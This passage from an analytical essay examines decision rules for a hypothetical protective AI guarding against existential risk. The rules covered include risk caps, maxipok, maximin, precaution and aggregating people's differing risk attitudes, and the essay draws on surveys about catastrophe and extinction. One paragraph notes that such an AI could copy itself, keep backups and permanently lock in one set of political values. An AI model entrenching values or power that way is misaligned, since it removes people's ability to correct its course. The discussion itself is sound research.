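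Because the rule conflicts with independence, people could get around the AI. Suppose a laboratory proposes an experiment with a 1.5% risk of extinction that would otherwise raise the value of the future from 100 to 200. The AI refuses because the risk is above 1%. The laboratory then asks to toss a coin and run the experiment only if it lands heads. The risk is now 0.75% and the expected value is 148.5, so the AI agrees. If the coin lands heads, the risk is 1.5% again, and an AI that reconsidered at that point would stop the experiment it had just approved.

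Arzac shows that an investor who cares only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin, and who accepts the axioms, must act as if ruin carried a fixed extra penalty. The protective AI would therefore subtract a penalty K whenever a catastrophe occurs, which changes the risk threshold to (V′ − V)/(V′ + K). A penalty of 890 gives a threshold of 1% for the gain from 100 to 110, but 9.2% for the gain to 200. Keeping the threshold at 1% would require a penalty of 9,800 for the gain to 200 and about 198 million for a gain to two million. An AI with a fixed cap on risk in effect treats extinction as worse whenever there is more to gain by risking it, which is hard to justify.

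Arzac argues that no cap on risk can be called optimal for an investor in advance, because the right level depends on what the investor would gain by accepting more risk. The same reasoning applies to a 1% cap on existential risk.

A cap may also rule out every option, as a 1% limit would if the background risk were 5% whatever the AI did. Roumasset's solution is to rank options by safety first, and by expected profit only once they are safe enough. Under this rule, when every option exceeds the cap, the AI takes the least risky one. It would then choose a future worth 20 with a 1.1% risk over one worth 200 with a 1.2% risk, even though it would accept an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk for a much smaller gain if both options were below 1%.

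*The safety first expected utility model* (Levy and Levy, 2009) reports experiments in which safety first played a crucial role in people's decisions but couldn't explain them alone. Its model combines ordinary utility with the probability of staying above the disaster level, so a large enough gain can still outweigh some extra risk. The model may describe people's decisions well without showing that they are right to give that probability separate weight. *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) points out that rules in this tradition assume the priority of survival as a preference rather than deriving it.

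### Maximin and precaution

Under maximin, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probabilities. In the running example, this rules out the activity at any x above zero, just as maxipok does. The two rules differ once the alternative also carries some risk. Bostrom observes that extinction is possible whatever anyone does, so under maximin people would choose whatever is best on the assumption that extinction is about to happen, which might mean simply enjoying the time left.

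If some futures are worse than extinction, maximin is even more dangerous than REU. REU ranks extinction above survival only when the chance of a miserable future is high enough. Maximin does so even when that chance is one in a trillion, because it compares only the worst possible outcomes, and a miserable future is worse than painless extinction.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers maximin generally "a terrible idea" for regulation because it is likely to reduce people's wellbeing. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, nevertheless describes four conditions under which the rule is attractive. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend eliminating those anyway. Maximin is more useful under Knightian uncertainty, when people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign them probabilities. Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty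 in the regulatory context* includes artificial intelligence among the problems that may involve such uncertainty. A superintelligent AI could presumably make better estimates than human regulators, though perhaps not for technologies that nobody has built.

Precautionary principles start from a similar worry. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one motive for them is that people have often ignored early warnings and suffered avoidable damage. In the mild form, uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing, which an expected-value maximiser can accept. A stronger form forbids any activity that might cause serious harm. Sunstein objects in *The Paralyzing Principle* that every option carries risks, so a universal policy of precaution would forbid every possible step, "including no step at all". For example, research on a virus might release it, but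 without the research there might be no vaccine when a similar virus appears naturally.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend the principle by limiting when it applies. His Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle adopts John Rawls's conditions for maximin, which is reasonable when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, and would find the worst results of the other options unacceptable. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, which addresses the objection that almost anything could conceivably end in disaster. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) treats Gardiner's version as an influential precautionary principle for catastrophes.

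With these conditions, the principle is much more sensible but covers little. Caring little about gains above the guaranteed minimum is close to giving every acceptable outcome the same value, 1. The principle therefore applies only if people were already nearly indifferent to large gains, and it doesn't give a protective AI any reason to ignore them. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) raises a different objection, that several separate practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's single principle does. Those practices can't be placed on one scale from weak to strong.

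### Futures between the best and the worthless

Maxipok ignores differences in value between good futures. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that these differences are large enough to matter. In their main example, small terrorist groups can make weapons capable of killing everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from these weapons from 1% to zero, but would also permanently reduce cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time.

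With the undiminished future worth 100, the world is worth 99 in expectation without the government and 95 with it. Maxipok recommends the government. MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of an action into two parts:

change in expected value = (P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K)

Here P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. P′ and K′ are the same quantities after the action. The first term is the action's existential impact, and the second is its trajectory impact. For the world government, the existential impact is 0.01 × 100, or +1, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100), or −5. Maxipok counts only the existential impact.

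Ordinary risk aversion doesn't justify the rule. Under risk-weighted expected utility (REU) with r(p) = p², the world without the government scores 98, still well above the 95 for the world with it. The world with the government scores higher only if the exponent is above 5.1, about twice the limit that Buchak's remarks suggest.

Maxipok is reliable only if the trajectory term is small whatever anyone does. If every future without a catastrophe were worth between 99.9 and 100, no government could reduce that value by more than 0.1, and removing a 1% risk of catastrophe would always outweigh the loss. MacAskill and Assadi use the name Dichotomy for the assumption that futures cluster near zero or near some high value and that no action can move them anywhere else. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is less useful if likely futures vary continuously in how good they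 are.

One reason to believe in Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation may eventually reach something close to the best. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Very rich people would not necessarily run out of selfish things to buy and spend the rest on doing good, because some selfish desires, such as the wish to own as much of the universe as possible, have no natural limit. People with moral aims may also be wrong about morality and, for example, fill the galaxies with temples.

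A ceiling on value could also make most good futures similar in value. It would have to be low enough for most of them to come near it, but high enough that the present world doesn't. MacAskill and Assadi add that badness seems to have no matching limit, since ten times as many people in torment looks about ten times as bad. If a happy civilisation around one star were already near the ceiling, a universe devoted to suffering could be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. A minute chance of such a universe would then make survival worse than extinction in expectation, which would undermine the case for maxipok.

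The remaining defence is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other, so that a future without it would be nearly worthless by comparison. One survey gives this some support, since over half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as the next. But sensations such as brightness rise much more slowly than the stimulus that causes them. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided about the claim, but deny that it would establish Dichotomy. If different groups settle different parts of space, only some may put their share to the best use, and the future's total value could be anywhere between nearly worthless and the best possible.

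One reader of the argument drew the opposite conclusion from the prospect of a divided universe. If thousands of independent groups shared the universe, their successes and failures would average out, and nobody could do much to change the total. Surviving until the division would then matter most. This is plausible for a very large number of unrelated groups, but less so if a few powers divide space between them or if all the groups inherit the same flawed institutions.

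MacAskill and Assadi also consider whether changes short of catastrophe fade over time. They think this century is at least as likely to make some values, institutions or division of power permanent as it is to bring extinction. An advanced AI enforcing a constitution could copy itself, keep backups and check that its goals had not changed. A protective AI would be such a system and could hold the future at 95 indefinitely. So even if Dichotomy were true of a world without such an AI, building one might make it false.

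### Replies on behalf of maxipok

Critics have objected that MacAskill and Assadi made Bostrom's rule more precise before attacking it. In their version, any action that is near-best overall in the highest-stakes decisions must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For instance, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact should achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. But Bostrom offered a rule of thumb, and refuting one requires showing that it does worse than the other rules people might follow, not just finding one case in which it fails. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that altruists turn to "grand challenges", decisions that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, but do not show that people who pursued these would choose better in practice.

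The same objection supports a weaker form of Dichotomy. Perhaps most permanent changes that lead away from the best futures leave less than a tenth of the value, and so count as existential catastrophes themselves. Maxipok would then be a good guide most of the time, even if there were exceptions such as the world government.

This is a fair defence of maxipok for a charity deciding which research to fund, but a much weaker one for a protective AI. A rule of thumb saves people from estimating things they can't estimate well, and it is safe only if they can set it aside when it gives an absurd answer. If designers made maxipok the AI's fixed objective, nobody would set it aside, so they would in effect have adopted the sharpened version. An AI that could estimate the 5% loss as well as the 1% risk would have no reason to ignore the loss.

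A reader of MacAskill and Assadi's summary, *Against Maxipok*, raised the more basic problem that people don't know how to reduce existential risk. Slowing AI development might reduce it, but so might pressing ahead to solve the safety problems before less careful developers build a dangerous system. However, maximising expected value requires the same estimates of risk, as well as estimates of how good each future in which humanity survives would be, so ignorance about risk doesn't favour it over maxipok.

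Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia could all accept an AI that stops people from ending the world, while an AI instructed to improve the world's values would alarm at least two of them. This is probably the best reason to give a protective AI a narrow task, but it does not justify letting the AI use any means that lowers the risk. The world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example also had a narrow task, and carrying it out permanently locked in a set of political values.

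## What is known about people's attitudes to catastrophe

No published survey seems to have asked people what chance of human extinction they would accept in exchange for large benefits. Researchers have asked about related matters, such as ordinary gambles, accidents that kill many people at once, and how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. The answers vary widely between people, and changing a question's wording can halve the typical answer.

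### Ordinary risk-taking

Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, measured willingness to take risks, along with patience, altruism and trust, in 80,000 people from 76 countries. They chose their questions by testing them against behaviour in experiments, and adjusted the sums of money in the questions to suit each country. Preferences varied substantially between countries, but even more between people in the same country. Age, gender and cognitive ability were related to preferences, though not in the same way everywhere.

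*The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences* (Becker, Borner and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 116 countries. According to a summary, *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, the ranking of countries is stable, which suggests that the national differences are real. But a protective AI that set one threshold for each country would still miss most of the disagreement, which is within countries.

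People also differ in how they weigh probabilities. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) cites an analysis of almost 18,000 choices between gambles for real money, in which about 80% of the 448 participants departed significantly from weighting outcomes by their probability. The usual pattern is to give small chances of a large loss or a large win more weight than their probability. Buchak's risk-avoidant person instead gives small chances of a large win less weight than that. REU with a convex risk function therefore doesn't describe how most people gamble, though it may be a reasonable rule.

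### One large accident or many small ones

Catastrophe aversion means preferring many separate small losses to one large loss with the same expected number of deaths. Rheinberger and Treich illustrate it with the US president and vice president, who do not fly together. Suppose every flight has a 1% chance of crashing. If they share a plane, the chance that both die is 1%. If they take separate planes, that chance falls to 0.01%, but the chance that exactly one dies is 1.98%. The expected number of deaths is 0.02 either way, but a catastrophe-averse planner prefers separate planes.

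The economist Thomas Schelling thought a family of four should fly together if one of four planes is defective and nobody knows which. Each person's chance of survival is the same however the family splits up, but flying together nearly eliminates the chance that some of them will mourn the others.

Most studies find that people tend to share Schelling's preference even when the victims are strangers. Of the 19 results in Rheinberger and Treich's review, 13 show people accepting the more catastrophic option, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. In one of these studies, 222 people compared 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground with the same number in separate accidents. The separate accidents seemed worse to 67% of them, and the single accident to 20%.

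One explanation is that people become numb to large numbers, so that the thousandth death in an accident adds less to their distress than the first. Rheinberger's own study of road accidents fits this, as its results imply that the badness of an accident rises with the number of deaths to the power of 0.84. If the formula is extended to an accident that kills 1,000 people, that accident is only as bad as about 330 accidents that each kill one person. But the study dealt with a handful of deaths a year, so it gives little reason to apply the formula to a thousand deaths, let alone eight billion. Blame may also matter, since participants in Rheinberger's research thought a planner should answer for a series of small accidents but tended to explain rare large ones as bad luck.

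Attitudes also vary with the type of hazard and with who is asked. A study of nuclear power found catastrophe aversion, perhaps because people dread nuclear accidents more than road accidents and have less control over them. A study of 22 senior French officials also found it, though they were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking of their jobs. In Sweden, members of the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death each, while officials were evenly split, with about 40% on each side and the rest indifferent.

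Nearly all this evidence comes from hypothetical choices by Americans and Europeans, and most of the scenarios put fewer than 1,000 lives at risk. Wording can also reverse the result. In a problem devised by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one in three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. 72% chose the certain option when the question described lives saved, but 78% chose the gamble when it described the same outcomes as deaths. In a later study that mentioned both the deaths and the lives saved, 43% chose the certain option.

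### Why fairness conflicts with catastrophe aversion

Some people who seem to accept catastrophes may be trying to be fair by sharing risk equally. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that this preference is incompatible with catastrophe aversion if outcomes are judged only by the number of deaths.

Suppose a planner can either expose one of two people to a 20% risk of death and the other to none, or expose each to an independent 10% risk. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 in both cases.

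| Risks | Nobody dies | One person dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 10% each | 81% | 18% | 1% |

Sharing the risk equally lowers the probability of exactly one death by two percentage points and raises the probabilities of no deaths and of two deaths by one point each. A planner who prefers equal sharing and looks only at the number of deaths must therefore prefer an even chance of no deaths or two deaths to one certain death. A catastrophe-averse planner has the opposite preference.

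Experiments on this conflict have given inconsistent results. Hammerton and colleagues, in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a group with an independent risk for every member. In the version with 100 people and a 1% risk each, 100 of 118 respondents approved of the certain death, a catastrophe-averse choice. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 preferred the independent risks.

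Keller and Sarin also asked how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Giving everyone the same dose would leave each with a 10% risk of death. Giving it all to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the southerners with 15%. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance, because equal doses make the number of deaths slightly more variable. But the standard deviation rises only from 2.96 deaths to 3, too little to notice, and participants' choices almost perfectly matched their views about which option was fairer.

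Planners can avoid Keeney's conflict by valuing fairness separately from the number of deaths. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, also distinguish a fair process, in which people face similar risks, from a fair result, in which they meet similar fates. A 1% chance that everyone dies is fair in both senses, because everyone faces the same risk and meets the same fate, whereas if 1% of humanity is certain to die, some people die and the rest survive. An AI that learned its attitude to catastrophe from people's choices about serum and train accidents might therefore misread their concern for fairness as indifference to the size of a disaster, and become too willing to risk extinction.

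### Extinction and near-extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a larger difference between the first two, but he thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the second would end humanity's future. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested his prediction with hypothetical catastrophes that killed 80% or 100% of people. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst, and these participants were asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. The table shows how many chose the second.

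| Version of the question | UK public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| With a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| If humanity survives, it will have a long and extremely good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit was right about most people's first reaction, but that reaction changes easily. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think mainly of the immediate victims and tend to overlook the future. In the British sample, the share who judged extinction uniquely bad rose to 47% when the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. The rise in the American sample was smaller and not statistically significant.

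The results matter for models like Jones's, in which only the expected number of deaths counts. Many people seem to start from a similar view, but a large number abandon it once someone mentions what extinction would prevent. A protective AI would have to decide whether to follow people's unprompted or prompted answers. People who have been prompted are considering more of the relevant facts, but the most effective prompt told them the future would be wonderful, which nobody can guarantee.

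Not everyone thinks human extinction would be bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 66% to 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought it would be bad. Another 21% to 27% called it neither good nor bad, and up to 9% called it good.

### The nearest thing to a stated threshold

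Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be for reducing the risk to be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". Participants could give any figure from 0% to 100%.

| Sample | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 Americans, 2022 | 30% | 39.7% | 32.8 points |
| 143 Chinese, 2023 | 40% | 41.3% | 28.0 points |
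| Americans, 2023, asked directly | 20% | 29.2% | 28.3 points |
| Americans, 2023, asked about a city first | 9.5% | 22.8% | 30.6 points |

The answers vary very widely on the 0-to-100 scale. Some of this variation is probably noise, because many people find percentages difficult. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would help separate noise from real disagreement. All the participants came from online panels.

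The last two rows come from an experiment with 1,000 people. Half of them first considered a city of one million and said how likely it would have to be that everyone there would die for preventing it to become the top priority. Answering this question first halved the median threshold for extinction, presumably because it drew attention to how many more people extinction would kill. The answers were still far from proportional to the number of people at risk. Humanity is about 8,000 times larger than the city, so someone who set the city's threshold at 20% and cared only about expected deaths would set humanity's at 0.0025%.

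In another experiment, with 568 participants, some received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value and were told to use it. Their median threshold was 20%, compared with 22% for the others.

These figures show the level of risk at which people would put preventing extinction ahead of healthcare and everything else, which depends partly on how much good they think extra spending would do. They are not risk thresholds in the sense used for a protective AI, because a person could put hospitals ahead of a 20% extinction risk and still refuse to let anyone add another 1% for economic growth.

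The thresholds people stated also had little connection with their other priorities. The question about the city lowered the thresholds but didn't change how participants divided limited resources between extinction and five other issues. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority, but another sample ranked it sixth out of eight issues, behind healthcare and homelessness. Participants disagreed more about its rank than about the rank of any other issue.

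### Polls about AI

Pollsters have recently asked people about trade-offs between safety and progress, but without stating the probability of disaster. In September 2026 Public First polled Americans for Politico, according to a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). Of those polled, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries in AI for the sake of safer systems, while 37% would take the risk in order to lead. A pause in developing more advanced systems had 48% support, while 31% wanted development to continue because of its benefits.

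In the same poll, 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% a small one and 7% none. These totals do not show whether the people who want development to continue think there is hardly any danger or think the danger is serious but worth accepting. Only people with the second view have a high risk threshold.

Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a poll published in the same month as Politico's, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Some people who supported a pause in the Politico poll might have preferred to slow development instead.

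A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey asked whether creating AI would be wrong regardless of the potential benefits, and 49.5% disagreed. Anyone who agrees believes that no benefit could justify creating AI. This view resembles maxipok, but people can object to AI for reasons unrelated to extinction.

People who worry about extinction don't necessarily treat it as a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, of whom 27% thought AI would probably cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title overstates this evidence, since a voter may care about extinction but consider the rent more pressing, or may doubt that any politician can prevent extinction.

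### Different beliefs about the danger

People with the same risk threshold will disagree about AI if they disagree about the facts. A 2023 survey of AI researchers found a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event began, their median answer was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend, and the wording and dates of the two surveys differed. But if everyone in both groups would accept a risk of 10%, the typical researcher would accept the risk from AI and the typical audience member would refuse it.

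Beliefs about a danger can also change faster than attitudes to risk are likely to. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. An AI that treated these answers as risk thresholds would conclude that liberals had become much more cautious, but they may only have come to think the danger was greater.

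A survey can avoid this problem by stating the probability, but people handle small probabilities badly, and some scales can't record them. *Public opinion about existential risk* criticises an earlier survey that labelled a 1 in 100 chance "no chance, almost no chance" and a 2 in 10 chance a "slight possibility". Someone who would accept a 1 in a million risk of extinction but not a 1 in 100 risk could not show that difference on such a scale.

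### Mistakes that look like attitudes

Some choices show how well people understand a problem rather than how much risk they want. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked participants to divide $100 million among projects to prevent three independent disasters, with the aim of minimising the chance that any disaster happened. Because the only possible outcomes were survival and disaster, participants should have chosen the same division regardless of their attitude to risk.

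Humanity has to survive every threat, so its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Suppose it has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall chance of 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% gives only 3.2%. Across experiments with 2,072 participants, people spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive, even when the instructions emphasised survival.

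People did better in a game that let them learn from experience. In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) had 157 people choose 100 times between two lotteries. The safe one paid 1p half the time. The risky one had a 5% chance of "extinction", which ended all further earnings, and otherwise paid 10p half the time.

In one version, players kept what they had already won. The best strategy was to play safe for 56 rounds and gamble afterwards, when there was less left to lose. Older people have reason to accept more risk for the same reason. Players did gamble more towards the end, but by round 50 they were already choosing the risky lottery about 47% of the time. In the other version, extinction also wiped out past winnings. Players chose the risky lottery only about 10% of the time at round 50, and they played close to the best strategy.

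Human extinction is more like the first version, since it would not undo the good in past lives. But players in the experiment could win at most £10, and they knew the exact odds. The experiment shows that people can understand why an irreversible loss is different, but it does not show how much risk they would accept if humanity were at stake.

### Risks to oneself and risks to everyone

Most of what is known about risk attitudes concerns people's own money or safety. Rheinberger and Treich describe an experiment in which attitudes to personal and group risks were highly correlated. This suggests that people who are cautious in one setting are also cautious in the other, though they may not accept the same level of risk in both. In another experiment, people were willing to pay more to insure against a loss that struck individuals independently than against one they would share with others.

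Extinction is the most widely shared loss possible. A person who thinks mainly of family might find a 1% chance that everyone dies slightly less bad than a 1% chance of being the only one to die, for the reason Schelling gave, while a person who cares about humanity's future would find it far worse. Surveys about driving or investments can't show which of these views someone holds.

Group behaviour is also an unreliable guide. In an experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, also in Rheinberger and Treich's review, six players started with €40 each and could contribute to a common fund over ten rounds, without communicating. If the fund reached €120, they kept the rest of their money. Otherwise they faced a 90% chance of losing it. If every player had contributed €2 a round, each would have kept €20 for certain, compared with an expected €4 if nobody contributed, yet only half of the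 ten groups reached the target. Groups succeeded much more often in later versions that let players communicate.

The players in those groups had probably just failed to coordinate, but an observer who saw only the failures might conclude that they had accepted a 90% risk. A protective AI could make the same mistake if it inferred how much risk people will tolerate from humanity's low spending on preventing extinction. Coleman and colleagues' American participants thought the world was spending about 2% of its income on reducing extinction risk and should be spending 11%.

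## Choosing for people who differ about risk

A cautious saver can keep her money in a bank while her neighbour buys shares, and neither bears the other's risk. Nobody can opt out of existential risk in this way. If the protective AI permits an experiment with a 1% chance of causing extinction, everyone faces that chance, including people who would never have agreed to it and people who gain nothing from the experiment.

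Suppose the AI protects five people and is considering activities that would each double the value of the future, from 100 to 200. The highest extinction risks the five would accept for such a gain are 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The AI has to set one limit for all of them.

| Procedure | Limit | People exposed to risks they reject | People denied activities they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the most cautious person | 0 | 0 | 4 |
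| Take the median | 1% | 2 | 2 |
| Take the average | 7.2% | 4 | 1 |
| Follow the boldest person | 30% | 4 | 0 |

Adopting the most cautious person's limit gives that person a veto over the other four. Among eight billion people, someone will certainly have a limit of zero, so this procedure would rule out every activity that added any risk.

The median is the limit that majority voting would produce. An activity with a 0.5% risk would win by three votes to two, and one with a 2% risk would lose by the same margin. The boldest person's limit makes up most of the average, which would let an activity with a 6% risk go ahead against the wishes of the other four. If she exaggerated and claimed a limit of 100%, the average would rise to 21%, but the median would stay at 1%.

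If the group adopts the median limit, the two most cautious people may die because of a risk they refused, while the two boldest miss out on a better future. The boldest may still get that future if somebody makes the activity safer, but a person whose limit is 30% because she is terminally ill may not live that long.

### What the disagreement is about

People can set the same limit on risk for different reasons. One person who accepts at most a 1% risk may think the activity would double the future's value but give enormous weight to the worst outcome. Another may weigh outcomes by their probabilities and think the activity would improve the future by only 1%. The AI could try to use evidence and argument to settle disagreements about how much the activity would improve the future. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, thinks people can hope to agree on probabilities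 and values, but sees little hope that they will ever agree on one attitude to risk.

Attitudes to risk also matter more here than in most decisions, because nobody can repeat a gamble with extinction. Cautious and bold people would make nearly the same choices over a long series of small bets.

Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler version of the problem, in which one person chooses for another. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma imagines two treatments. One is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years, and the other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18. The second takes away fewer years on average (1.8), but the patient could sensibly refuse it. If a doctor has to decide for her, some philosophers would allow any rational attitude to risk, including the doctor's own. Others would require one particular attitude whatever the patient thinks, and still others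 would require the doctor to use the patient's attitude.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* points out that the same problem arises for ordinary AI agents. An agent that serves one user can at least adopt that user's attitude to risk, but a protective AI would have to make a single choice for eight billion people whose attitudes differ.

### Buchak's Risk Principle

Under Buchak's Risk Principle, anyone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that a reasonable person could have.

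Only some rational attitudes toward risk are reasonable. A rational attitude only has to be consistent, while a reasonable one must also give some weight to good outcomes. Buchak imagines a student for whom success as a musician would be worth ten times as much as success as a lawyer. If she has a 10% chance of succeeding in music, she can reasonably choose either career, but if she has a 98% chance, choosing law is unreasonably cautious. Maximin is unreasonable for a similar reason, since it ranks options only by their worst possible outcomes.

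Buchak suggests that reasonable caution gives the worse half of the outcomes at most about five times the weight of the better half. She calls this limit very speculative, but it is close to the extra weight that people gave to the worse-off half of a group in a study of medical choices. The limit corresponds to r(0.5) = 1/6. With a power function, the highest acceptable risk is then 3.6% for the gain to 110 and 23.5% for the gain to 200.

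These limits depend heavily on the choice of a power function. The value of r at 0.5 barely constrains its values near 1, which matter for small extinction risks. Other convex functions with r(0.5) = 1/6 would give limits anywhere from almost zero to 5.5% for the smaller gain, and from almost zero to 30% for the larger. To apply the Risk Principle, the AI would need to know how much weight a reasonable person could give to the worst 1% of outcomes, and Buchak's figure for the worse half doesn't determine that.

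If the five people agree about the values and differ only in their attitudes to risk, four of them are more cautious than the power-function limit allows. An AI that knew nothing about them would assume the most cautious reasonable attitude and permit a 23.5% risk, which only one of them would accept. An AI that knew their attitudes would have to decide whether to follow the ones it considered unreasonable, a question Buchak leaves open.

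Her argument for the cautious default rests on the complaint a person could make if a gamble taken for them turns out badly. The chooser can answer that the person wanted to take the gamble or that no reasonable person would have refused it, but has no defence if neither is true. The standard is looser for preferences about outcomes. Someone buying ice cream for a friend may pick chocolate because slightly more people like it, but the fact that slightly more people would take a serious gamble doesn't justify taking it on the friend's behalf.

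Buchak admits that she can't explain why people may complain about too much risk but not about too much caution, and relies on how people behave in ordinary life. A driver who finds that the rear seat belts are broken must ask the passengers before driving them anywhere. But the driver may have the belts repaired without asking, even if this makes everyone late and all the passengers would rather have travelled without belts.

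In a talk, Buchak (2026) closely linked making risky choices for another person to distributing benefits and burdens among people. Thoma discusses an earlier version of this idea, in which a person's possible futures have competing claims and the worse ones deserve priority. That might explain the preference for caution. But Thoma notes that the same reasoning seems to require caution even when choosing for someone known to like risk, whereas Buchak would defer to that person.

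Buchak first used the Risk Principle to argue for giving priority to the worse off. She imagined people choosing rules for society as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) considers the equal-chance assumption untenable. This objection threatens Buchak's theory of distribution more than the Risk Principle, which doesn't depend on the assumption.

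### Choosing for people who don't exist yet

A superintelligent AI could learn living people's attitudes to risk by asking them, but it couldn't ask future people, who have the most to lose from a catastrophe. Buchak therefore extends her principle to future people, arguing that a choice should be very cautious when its largest effects fall on a large group of them. People alive now should not simply substitute their own attitudes, because future people haven't authorised them to do so and there is little evidence that the two groups will feel the same way about risk.

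Buchak illustrates this with invented numbers for climate policy. Without limits on emissions, future people face a 5% chance of drastic warming, worth −10,000 to them, and otherwise get 500. Limits cut the chance of drastic warming to 1%, but otherwise give them 0. The expected value is −25 without limits and −100 with them, which favours having no limits. With r(p) = p^2.5, the scores are −764 without limits and −248 with them, and limits score higher at any exponent above about 1.2.

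Present people lose only 1,000 from drastic warming and would still prefer no limits. But cautious future people prefer limits by a larger margin, and Buchak assumes there are at least as many future people as present ones. She concludes that the policy should be no riskier than one that balances the two groups evenly. She doesn't say how to combine attitudes to risk in general. She sees some merit in requiring everyone's consent, but thinks it may be too cautious because it ignores the bolder people entirely.

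### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew thinks Buchak is right to favour the cautious but goes too far. *What we together risk* (2021) describes two companions who agree about how good and how likely each outcome is, but one wants to turn back and the other to continue. In Pettigrew's later version, eight hikers are roped together on a snow-covered mountain. The leader reaches a section where a fall would drag the whole group down and injure them badly, and the weather leaves no time to consult the others. She knows that all eight place the same value on the summit, on a safe descent and on avoiding injury, and that three of them would go down and five would go on.

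Pettigrew's view is that she should go down. The three hikers don't each have a veto, but their attitudes get extra weight. One way to do this is to give the group a risk function that is a weighted average of the members' own:

R(p) = λ₁R₁(p) + λ₂R₂(p) + … + λₙRₙ(p)

The weights, λ, add up to 1 and are larger for more cautious people.

Suppose the summit is worth 100, going down is worth 90, a fall is worth 0, and the chance of a fall is 7%. The five bolder hikers weigh outcomes by their probabilities, so going on scores 93 for them. For the three cautious hikers, who use r(p) = p², it scores 86.5. With equal weights, the group's average is 90.6, so the leader goes on. If each cautious hiker counts double, the average falls to 89.4 and she turns back.

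Pettigrew makes two other changes to Buchak's principle. The first is to use partial evidence about a person's attitude to risk. On a strict reading of Buchak, a one in a million chance that a friend would refuse a gamble is enough to rule it out, however strong the evidence that the friend loves risk. Pettigrew would follow the evidence but give cautious attitudes somewhat more weight than it supports. Buchak allows for reliable evidence about someone's attitude, so in practice the two may differ only slightly. The second change concerns groups. Pettigrew thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable citizens consider them too dangerous, provided it has given those citizens extra weight.

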